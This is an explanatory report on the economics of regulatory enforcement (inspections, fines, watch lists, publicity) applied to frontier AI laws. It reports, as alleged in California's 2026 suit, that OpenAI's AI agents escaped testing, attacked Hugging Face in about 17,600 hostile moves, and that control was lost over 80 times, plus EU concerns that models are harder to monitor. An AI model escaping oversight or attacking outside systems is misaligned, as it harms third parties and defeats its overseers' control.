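A mill may also pollute less after an inspection and still be breaking the law. In Quebec, a mill's legal limits rose with its output. Inspections reduced suspended solids relative to the limit, but the fall in BOD relative to its limit was too small to distinguish from chance. Mills may have cut production after an inspection, which would have lowered both the discharge and the limit. This could not be checked because the production figures were confidential.

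Inspections also got mills to file their reports, which matters for any law that relies on firms to report on themselves. Across all 59 mills, the ministry received 88% of the monthly reports due. Among mills that had already been inspected, it received 96%. For the 13 mills with the worst records, the rate was 58% overall and 88% after an inspection. Larger mills reported more reliably and were inspected more often, but the link between inspection and reporting remained after adjusting for size.

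Laplante and Rilstone found no sign that mills relaxed after an inspection, although the ministry came so rarely that a mill could have done so for years. They suggest that an inspection may lead a mill to buy equipment, give its staff new duties or learn what the rules require. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes some support for the last of these. In a survey of Danish livestock farmers, those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not. Farmers who intend to comply may make more effort to learn the rules, so knowledge probably does not explain the whole difference.

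Extra inspections may achieve less in a programme that already has many. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that further inspections raised compliance only weakly, while fines reduced violations significantly. Where mills already expect inspectors, they learn little from one more visit. The first visits by a regulator that has never inspected anyone could do much more.

### Workplaces chosen by lot

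All these estimates depend on statistical adjustments for the way inspectors chose their mills. The cleanest evidence that inspections work comes from workplace safety, because California's safety regulator picked some of its inspections at random in high-injury industries. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% in the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

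The researchers measured injuries through workers' compensation insurance claims rather than employers' reports to the safety regulator. If inspections also led employers to record injuries more carefully, the true fall in injuries was larger than 9.4%.

Factory inspectors look for visible hazards that a manager can often fix within days, such as a missing guard on a saw. An inspector at an AI company would seldom find anything so simple. The experiment shows that a regulator's visit can change what a firm does, even when the firm had given no cause for suspicion, but the 9.4% figure cannot be applied to AI.

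### Why extra random inspections did little in Gujarat

The largest experiment on pollution inspections covered 960 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of the plants and had to assign the extra visits by lot. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the rest.

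The authors attributed the weak result to the choice of plants. When Gujarat's officials decided where to inspect, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. They visited half of all plants less than once a year, but could visit those they suspected most ten times. The lottery sent inspectors to ordinary plants, where they found fewer extreme violations.

That mattered because the regulator kept its severe punishments, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators. A plant slightly over the limit could expect a warning at most. The extra inspections therefore made officials more likely to find small violations but hardly changed the chance of a serious penalty, so the expected penalty in the deterrence condition rose little.

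Suppose 10 out of 100 plants are extreme violators and the regulator can make 20 more visits. If it chooses plants at random, it will reach two of the ten on average. If it instead visits 20 plants that its officials suspect, and they are right about half of them, it will reach all ten.

Duflo and her colleagues estimated that visits chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That ratio comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how officials choose and how plants respond. They did directly observe that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators.

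Random visits are still useful, because officials who choose their own targets can spare a plant whose owner bribes them, and a regulator that visits only the plants it suspects never learns what the others are doing. The Gujarat officials also had good information, since they knew the plants and could often spot a dirty one from the road.

A regulator that wants the largest improvement should visit firms that are doing badly and could do better at a reasonable cost. These are not always the dirtiest plants. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that frequent violators may or may not respond more to enforcement, because compliance may be unusually expensive for them. Such firms may keep violating however often inspectors come.

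Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied randomly assigned federal workplace safety inspections and estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They calculated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where their model predicted the largest benefit.

### Harrington's puzzle

Winston Harrington, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, described a puzzle in a 1988 article. American regulators inspected most plants rarely. They seldom fined the violations they found, and the fines were small. By the standard condition for compliance, most plants should have broken the rules, but most appeared to comply most of the time.

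Harrington's answer was that a regulator can inspect most plants rarely and move the ones it catches breaking the rules into a group that it inspects much more often. Plants then have a reason to comply, either to stay out of the second group or to get out of it.

Suppose a plant saves $100,000 a year by violating, and the law caps the fine at $150,000. If the agency inspects each plant once every two years on average and fines every violation it finds, the expected penalty is 0.5 × $150,000 = $75,000 a year. That is less than the plant saves, so it violates every year. To make it comply, the agency would have to raise the annual chance of inspection to two in three.

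Now suppose the agency keeps two lists. On the ordinary list, a plant has a 10% chance of inspection each year, and a plant caught violating gets a warning and moves to the watch list. On the watch list, the chance of inspection is 50%. A plant caught violating there pays the $150,000 fine and stays on the list. A plant that passes an inspection there has a one-in-four chance of returning to the ordinary list.

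A plant that violates on the ordinary list stays there for ten years on average before an inspector catches it. If it then complies, it spends an average of eight years on the watch list, since it has a 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% chance of leaving each year. The plant can choose between three main strategies:

| Strategy | Average cost per year | Share of years in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Always violate | $75,000 in fines, once on the watch list | 0% |
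| Always comply | $100,000 | 100% |
| Violate on the ordinary list, comply on the watch list | $44,000 | 44% |

The $44,000 figure comes from paying $100,000 in eight years out of every eighteen. This is the plant's cheapest choice, so it now complies 44% of the time, even though the expected fine in any single year is less than the cost of complying. Complying while on the watch list lowers the plant's fine and also gives it a chance of ten more years with little supervision.

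The scheme also takes fewer inspections. Over eighteen years the agency inspects the plant five times, once while it is on the ordinary list and four times while it is on the watch list. Inspecting every plant once every two years would take nine inspections per plant and achieve no compliance.

This plant still violates whenever it is on the ordinary list, because getting caught there brings no immediate penalty. To make plants comply from the start, being on the watch list has to be costly even for plants that comply. Suppose it costs a plant an extra $50,000 a year in staff time, paperwork and interrupted production. An average stay of eight years then costs $400,000, and a violation on the ordinary list carries a 10% chance of that, or an expected penalty of $40,000. A plant that could save only $30,000 a year by violating will now comply on both lists. Gray and Shadbegian likewise conclude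 from this kind of model that firms will invest in compliance early, and by more than a single year's expected penalty would justify, to be placed in the cooperative group.

The scheme fails if plants do not know that the lists exist, or if the regulator forgets which plants are on them. Eric Helland tested the idea on American paper mills in a 1998 article and found only qualified support for it. A mill caught in violation got more inspections, but only for a quarter or two. If mills stay on the watch list so briefly, the extra cost of being on it would be far too small to make a mill on the ordinary list comply.

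### Was compliance ever that high?

Harrington's puzzle starts from a high rate of compliance, but the true rate may have been lower than it looked, partly because of how regulators counted. Laplante and Rilstone explain that inspections were so rare that regulators presumed a plant complied if it had installed the right equipment and sent in its reports. A plant could do both and still exceed its limits.

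Where researchers could compare discharges with limits, violations were common. The Quebec mills exceeded their limits for BOD in 36% of months and for suspended solids in 37%. Mills in the American sample exceeded their BOD limits in 25% of months. These rates come from the mills' own reports, and they fit Cynthia Giles's figure of a quarter or more for serious violations under many federal rules.

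Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle, two Norwegian economists, argued in 2006 that the puzzle largely disappears when serious and minor violations are counted separately. They found that minor violations in Norway were common and brought little punishment, as the standard theory predicts. Serious violations were rare, and the regulator could credibly threaten harsh penalties for them. This also fits what happened in Gujarat, where plants had little reason to worry about small violations.

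Plants may also have reported falsely. Laplante and Rilstone tested this by comparing the monthly reports with samples that the mills took while an inspector was present. The BOD figures were almost identical. Readings for suspended solids were 24% higher with an inspector present, but with only 54 inspections that gap could easily have been due to chance. Laplante and Rilstone call the test very simple. It could not detect a mill that ran its treatment plant properly all month because an inspector had come, and it provides no evidence about months without a visit. Inspectors could not check old reports either, because the water had already flowed away.

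Telle later ran a randomized field experiment with Norway's environmental regulator, published in 2013. On-site inspectors found more violations than firms disclosed in their own reports. High compliance in self-reports is therefore weak evidence that rare inspections are enough.

Harrington's scheme still gives more compliance per inspection than treating every plant alike, whatever the true rate of compliance was. But the compliance reported in the 1980s does not prove that firms will obey rules that nobody checks.

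In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack (2014) reviewed the evidence from pollution, tax and workplace safety. They concluded that traditional inspections and sanctions have important deterrent effects, but that deterrence cannot explain all of firms' environmental behaviour.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The American state laws on frontier AI do not provide for routine inspections, so their enforcers have to wait for complaints, press reports or the developer's own disclosures. In the two-list example, this amounts to never inspecting the firms on the ordinary list. A developer could still come under close scrutiny, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face, but only because something had already gone wrong in public.

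New York City has tried this approach with a different kind of AI rule. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues measured the response by having 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results for 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates for 13.

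Not all of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. The authors call this result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Outsiders face the same problem when developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

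The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violators. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had also reviewed 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

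The lack of complaints is unsurprising because rejected applicants usually do not know whether software scored their applications. Outsiders have even less information when a frontier developer skips a test that it promised to run.

The comparison is limited because thousands of employers in New York City might use a hiring tool, while the AI laws cover a handful of companies that journalists and advocacy groups follow closely. Anyone can check in minutes whether a large developer has posted its safety framework. But outside attention helps least with the most important duties, such as following the framework inside the company. Outsiders can see as little of that as a rejected applicant can see of how an employer uses a hiring tool.

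### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office can go looking for violations. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) relies on a Commission statement of 1 September, but news of the requests was out by 26 August.

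The reports also differ on what the Commission asked and of whom. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name those developers. The figure of 30 therefore overstates how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

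According to Euractiv, the safety questions covered these subjects:

- how the developer protects its models against theft, by people or by an AI;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

These requests are closer to self-reporting than to inspection, because the company writes the answers and the Commission has to judge whether they are true. The AI Office also has stronger powers. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, much as the paper-mill inspector takes his own sample. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected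 the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests with model evaluations where necessary.

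Checking compliance takes staff, and the published staff numbers for the European Commission's AI Office vary. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer in which Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Days later, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

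If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have nearly doubled, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from late September that still put the unit at about 40 people. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the 38 may be people who already worked in the safety unit. In each case, about 40 people were responsible for the safety of the most advanced models in the autumn of 2026. Pour Demain wants 160 or more for all general-purpose models by 2030.

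The AI Office's forty people could visit a few dozen paper mills very often, and they have fewer companies to supervise than Gujarat's officials did, so they have less need to choose between firms. They still have to choose which models and claims to check, and for that they need something like the Gujarat officials' knowledge of which plants were dirty. The office's complaint tool, whistleblower tool and channel for companies that build on others' models could supply leads, but only if someone notices a problem and reports it.

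The Office's general approach looks a little like Harrington's. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first tool, with formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers got no request in August because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A provider that cooperates can therefore avoid formal demands, as a plant on the ordinary list avoids most inspections.

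But Harrington's scheme works only if firms know what will move them to the watch list and how much worse off they will be there. The Commission's account includes neither. Dialogue also doesn't replace inspection on the ordinary list, where even a 10% chance of a visit each year helped deter violations. A provider that talks readily to officials but misleads them could stay in the cooperative group for years.

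Before August, the Office could not require access to a model. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen had told Parliament that access would become mandatory once the new powers applied. A regulator that used those powers to test a few models each year, including some from providers it had no reason to doubt, would also learn how far it could trust providers' written answers.

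## How large the penalties are

Inspections change little if nothing happens to the firms that fail them, as the experiment in Gujarat showed. Economists have found that fines sometimes work well, even when they seem small relative to a factory's revenue. The AI laws also rely on fines, but a frontier developer can gain far more than a paper mill by breaking a rule.

### What one fine did to other paper mills

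Paper mills provide some of the best evidence on fines, as they do on inspections. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. They combined the mills' monthly reports of organic waste and suspended solids with the regulators' records of inspections, formal warnings and fines. The authorities inspected each mill about once a year. Just under half of the mills broke a limit at least once, and a little over 2% of all the mills broke one in an average month.

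Fines were rare and small. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000. Spread over all the mills and years, the fines come to about $590 per mill per year. Under Becker's model, an expected fine of that size should have deterred almost nobody.

To measure the effect of fines, Shimshack and Ward related each mill's chance of a violation in a given month to whether its regulator had fined any mill in the previous 12 months. They separately measured whether the regulator had fined that mill itself, to capture any extra effect on the fined mill. They also adjusted for how regulators chose which mills to inspect.

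In the year after a fine, violations across the state were about 64% lower than they would otherwise have been, with estimates for individual states ranging from 31% to 75%. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Including the fined mill's extra response raised the first-year reduction only to 67%, so mills that only heard about the fine responded almost as strongly as the mill that paid it. In a simple comparison without a statistical model, violations were 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years.

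Earlier studies had looked only at the plant that received the sanction, so they would have missed nearly all of this.

Regulators also took 44 formal actions that involved no payment, such as orders to comply and notices of violation. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. An additional inspection reduced a mill's violations over the following year, but by much less than a fine did, and the effect had mostly disappeared a year later.

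Shimshack and Ward attribute the results to what managers learn about their regulator. A fine shows that the regulator will make polluters pay, while a formal notice without a fine gives managers little reason to change their view of it. The size of a fine seemed to matter less than whether the regulator imposed one. A 1% larger fine was associated with only about 0.11% fewer violations, which implies that doubling a fine would cut violations by roughly 7%.

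All 24 fines came from eight authorities, so a few unusual cases could have shaped the result. A state that starts fining may also be getting stricter in other ways, perhaps under a new agency head, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of those other changes. The mills reported their own pollution, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present, even after a recent fine.

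One reason such small fines worked is that compliance was probably cheap. The average mill discharged only about 35% of what its permit allowed, and Shimshack and Ward attribute violations mostly to choices about production, maintenance and attention. A fine can also bring bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator, which may hurt a mill more than the payment does. The study therefore does not show that a small fine would stop a violation worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

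It does suggest that general deterrence can work in a small industry. There were about nine mills for each authority, close to the number of large frontier developers. If a regulator fined one developer, the others would hear about it.

### Mills that already complied

In a 2008 article, Shimshack and Ward returned to the paper industry and looked at how much mills discharged, as well as whether they broke their limits. After a regulator fined one mill, many mills that were already well within their limits cut their discharges further. Mills that had been violating often cut theirs by more than the law required.

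A mill cannot control its discharge exactly, so a careful manager aims below the limit to allow for bad days. If the limit is 30 milligrams per litre, a mill might aim for 20, then lower its target to 17 if its managers come to think a fine is more likely. Counting violations would leave out that improvement, so it understates the effect of fines.

Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, found the same pattern in the wider research. Enforcement reduced later violations at both the targeted firm and other firms, and it also reduced pollution.

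A frontier developer has no numerical limit to stay below, but it can leave a margin by adding safeguards before its tests require them.

### Higher maximums and rising fines

Legislators can raise the maximum fine without hiring more inspectors. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency sharply raised its penalties for breaking the rules on hazardous waste. In a 2002 article, Sarah Stafford, an economist at the College of William & Mary, compared violations before and after the change and found that they fell, but not by much considering how far the penalties had risen. Shimshack and Ward point out that she had data on the fines the agency could impose but not on the fines it actually imposed. Firms may have doubted that they would face the new maximum.

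A regulator can also start with small fines and raise them for firms that keep violating. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the value of this approach for enforcing American air pollution rules in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). Regulators label persistent offenders "high priority violators", inspect them more closely and fine them more heavily. This is similar to Harrington's watch list, but adds larger fines.

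The three economists built a model in which each plant repeatedly decides whether to invest in cleaner equipment, given its record and the penalties it expects. They used plants' actual decisions to estimate how burdensome plants found the investment, the fines and the high-priority label. When they simulated a regulator that ignored plants' records but collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution rose by 164%.

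Escalation helps because a regulator doesn't know what compliance costs each plant. Plants that can comply cheaply will do so after a warning or a small fine, and the regulator can keep large fines for the rest. The 164% figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumption about how far ahead managers look. Helland found that mills stayed under extra scrutiny for only a quarter or two, and escalation would have less effect if regulators relax that quickly.

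In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine triples after the first violation, a simple form of escalation. Whether that matters to a frontier developer depends on how the fines compare with what it could gain by violating the rules.

### The fines beside a developer's revenue

Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. That is roughly $95,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The European maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be about $1.5 billion.

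A safety rule might, for example, require more testing that delays a new model by a month. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month, the delay would cost $500 million if it reduced that month's revenue by 12%. The developer would then gain $500 million by breaking the rule. If it counts only the fine, it complies when the fine multiplied by the probability of detection is at least $500 million.

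| Law | Largest fine | Equivalent in revenue | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 11 days | One in three |

The state fines fall far short of what deterrence requires. If California caught one violation in ten, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $100,000 to the company. That may be enough for duties that cost little, such as posting a document on a website, but it is far too little for a duty that could delay a product.

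The European fine could work, but the AI Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year, which matters a lot for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, and 3% of that is $390 million, which could not deter a $500 million gain even if detection were certain. Turnover would have to be at least $16.7 billion for the fine to match that gain. If an investigation took a year or two, the fine would probably be based on a later year's higher turnover, and so could be larger.

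The Commission also needs to catch one violation in three and impose the maximum penalty each time. If it typically imposed a third of the maximum, it would have to catch every violation. Regulators rarely start at the maximum. The AI Office has about 40 people working on the safety of the most advanced models.

All these figures leave out reputational and other losses, which may have mattered a great deal to the paper mills.

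### Counting violations by the day

The Clean Water Act caps fines per day for each violation. The 1972 Act set the cap at $10,000, Congress raised it to $25,000 in 1987, and adjustments for inflation have since taken it above $68,000. A plant that exceeds a daily limit for 100 days therefore risks a penalty of more than $6.8 million. In a 1986 case involving a Virginia meat-packing company, a federal appeals court held that exceeding a monthly average limit counted as a violation on every day of that month.

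California's SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts a year is one violation or 365, which could make a large difference to the fine. Suppose a developer skips a required safeguard, gains a one-off $500 million, and risks a fine of $1 million a day until it complies. If it is certain it will be caught, the fine outweighs the gain after 500 days. If it expects a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine outweighs the gain only after 1,000 days.

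The result changes if the gain also builds up daily. A developer that gains $500 million a year by leaving out a safeguard gains about $1.37 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would stay below the gain however long the violation lasted. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the daily fine would have to be at least $4.1 million to offset the gain on average.

Daily counting also gives a firm a reason to end a violation. A single fixed fine stays the same however long the violation lasts, while a daily fine grows each day. But a court would have to decide when the violation ended. If a developer releases a model without running a promised test, the violation might end on the release date, when the developer runs the test, or when it withdraws the model.

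### California's suit against OpenAI

How to count violations is also a central question in California's case against OpenAI. In November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and made roughly 17,600 hostile moves over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, and that not all of them were necessarily successful attacks on outsiders.

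Bonta invokes two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. The title page of his complaint does not mention SB 53, and neither does the summary of his claims quoted in Lansing (2026), *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*.

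There are practical reasons for that choice. Pho reported that SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has named a newer document as its SB 53 framework, so breaking the older one might not violate that law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can argue that OpenAI misled the public whichever document was its official framework. The same law also lets a court treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 could still enter the case.

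The state is asking for four things:

- an injunction, which would require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models;
- disgorgement, which means giving up money gained through the unlawful conduct;
- abatement of the alleged nuisance;
- a civil penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The $2,500 penalty is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum, but the older law could produce a larger total. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 hostile moves, they would owe up to $88 million. If it counted each person OpenAI misled about its safeguards, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion.

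California courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted more than 270,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, many of them individual brochures and other marketing materials, and set the penalty at $1,250 each. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022. The judge in the OpenAI case would have similar freedom, within the constitutional ban on excessive fines. This makes the penalty hard for a developer to predict, which may deter cautious companies and encourage optimistic ones.

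Disgorgement removes a firm's gain from a violation but doesn't deter on its own, because the firm still comes out ahead on average unless detection is certain. If the gain is $500 million and the chance of detection is one in three, the firm keeps an average of $333 million. American pollution regulators therefore calculate what a firm saved by not complying and add a further amount for the seriousness of the violation.

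The injunction and the abatement order could cost more than the fines. In a nuisance case over lead paint, ten Californian cities and counties won an order making three companies pay to remove the hazard from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta could ask for limits on how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI has accepted a short interruption before, pausing training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and resuming on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's report on the complaint.

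Bonta has not yet proved any of this, and OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened its safeguards and published reports on the incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding information about "the full universe of incidents" it knows of. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a developer can keep the number of its violations unknown, it also limits its penalty, because a court can fine it only for violations that the state can prove.

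### Other consumer-protection suits

Florida used the same kind of law several months earlier. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued in June under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and also brought negligence, public nuisance and other claims. Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's. The state sued Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as five OpenAI companies. A personal claim can deter executives in a way that a corporate fine cannot, because they seldom pay the company's fine themselves.

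Private groups can use California's law too. In November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

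Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A private group can win an injunction, but it must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe. But a temporary halt could cost a developer far more than any fine in the state AI laws.

Consumer-protection law is attractive to an enforcer because it already exists, it applies to companies of every size, and courts have decades of experience with it. But it works best after something has gone wrong or a company has made a misleading public statement. A developer that promised little and had no public incident would give the state much less to sue over.

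### Harm larger than the company

Fines are also limited by what a company owns, and no legislature can remove that limit. A party is "judgment proof" if it lacks the money to pay for the harm it causes. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that such a party will tend to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

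Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents an average of $25 billion in harm, so society would want the developer to take it. Now suppose the developer is worth $300 billion and would lose everything if the catastrophe happened. The precaution reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.5% of $300 billion, which is $1.5 billion. The developer therefore saves money on average by skipping the precaution, even if the courts would certainly hold it responsible.

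Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers supports Shavell's argument. Small producers could go bankrupt and leave polluting wells behind, so the state began to require every producer to buy a bond that would pay for the clean-up. Some producers, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, left the industry immediately. The smaller firms that stayed cut production slightly, and pollution from wells fell sharply.

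Compulsory insurance of this kind could make developers take moderate risks more seriously. An insurer would also have its own reason to check a developer's precautions. But insurers also have limited assets, and no policy would cover $5 trillion.

Shavell's 1984 article on liability and regulation proposed regulating the precaution itself for harms of this size. The state can then punish a developer for skipping a safeguard before any harm occurs, and the fine has to outweigh only the cost of the safeguard. The developer in the example saves $2 billion by skipping it, so with a 50% chance of detection, a $4 billion fine would be enough, and a company worth $300 billion could pay it.

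The AI laws follow this approach in principle, since a developer can violate them without causing harm. But the fines are too small to offset the $2 billion saving in the example. Even the European maximum is only $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The approach also works only if someone discovers the missing precaution in time.

The threat of prison does not depend on a company's wealth. Shimshack and Ward see the criminal penalties for falsifying pollution reports as a strong reason for mills to report truthfully, because employees bear the punishment. The penalties in the state AI laws are civil fines.

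### Orders to withdraw a model

A government can also take away a developer's right to sell a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, without using any of the four AI safety laws. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

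The order took effect quickly, and 19 days without its best models probably cost Anthropic far more than $1 million. But a severe sanction deters violations only if breaking the rules makes the sanction more likely. Suppose a withdrawal costs a developer $2 billion. If the chance of withdrawal is 20% whether or not the developer follows its safety framework, the threat gives it no reason to follow the framework. If the chance is 5% when it follows the framework and 30% when it doesn't, breaking the framework raises the chance by 25 percentage points and the expected loss by $500 million. Export controls serve national security, and the government can use them against a company that has broken no safety rule.

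The European power is more closely linked to safety duties. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments it offers binding. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

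A withdrawal could cost much more than that fine. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, and all those sales depended on the model, it would lose about $27 million a day. After 55 days the loss would pass $1.5 billion, and it would keep growing until the Commission was satisfied.

The severity of withdrawing a model is also a reason not to do it. Hospitals, software companies and public agencies that had built services on the model would lose those services and complain to the Commission. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to keep withdrawal for extreme cases, as Gujarat's regulator did with closing factories. A restriction on one risky feature, or on new customers, would cause less disruption and be a more believable threat.

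No order can fully recall a model once its developer has published the weights. The developer can remove the files from its website, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

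## Publicity as a sanction

California's fines are so small compared with a large developer's revenue that deterrence there depends mostly on R, a violator's losses beyond the fine. Bad publicity can be a large part of R. It may drive away customers, staff or investors, and a government can create it at little expense by issuing a press release.

Publicity takes three main forms, and each needs somebody to react:

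- **Naming.** A regulator announces that a particular firm broke a rule. This works if the firm's workers, customers or neighbours then make trouble for it, or if managers elsewhere fear the same treatment.
- **Compulsory publication.** Every firm has to release figures on its own performance, good or bad. Someone has to read the figures and act on them, although that can be the firm's own staff.
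- **Ranking.** A regulator or an outside group grades firms against each other. Customers or investors have to be able to move to a better firm, or managers have to care how they compare with their rivals.

### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence on publicly naming violators comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large.

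Johnson (2020, *Regulation by Shaming*) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the larger fine. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so firms could not aim to stay just under it. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

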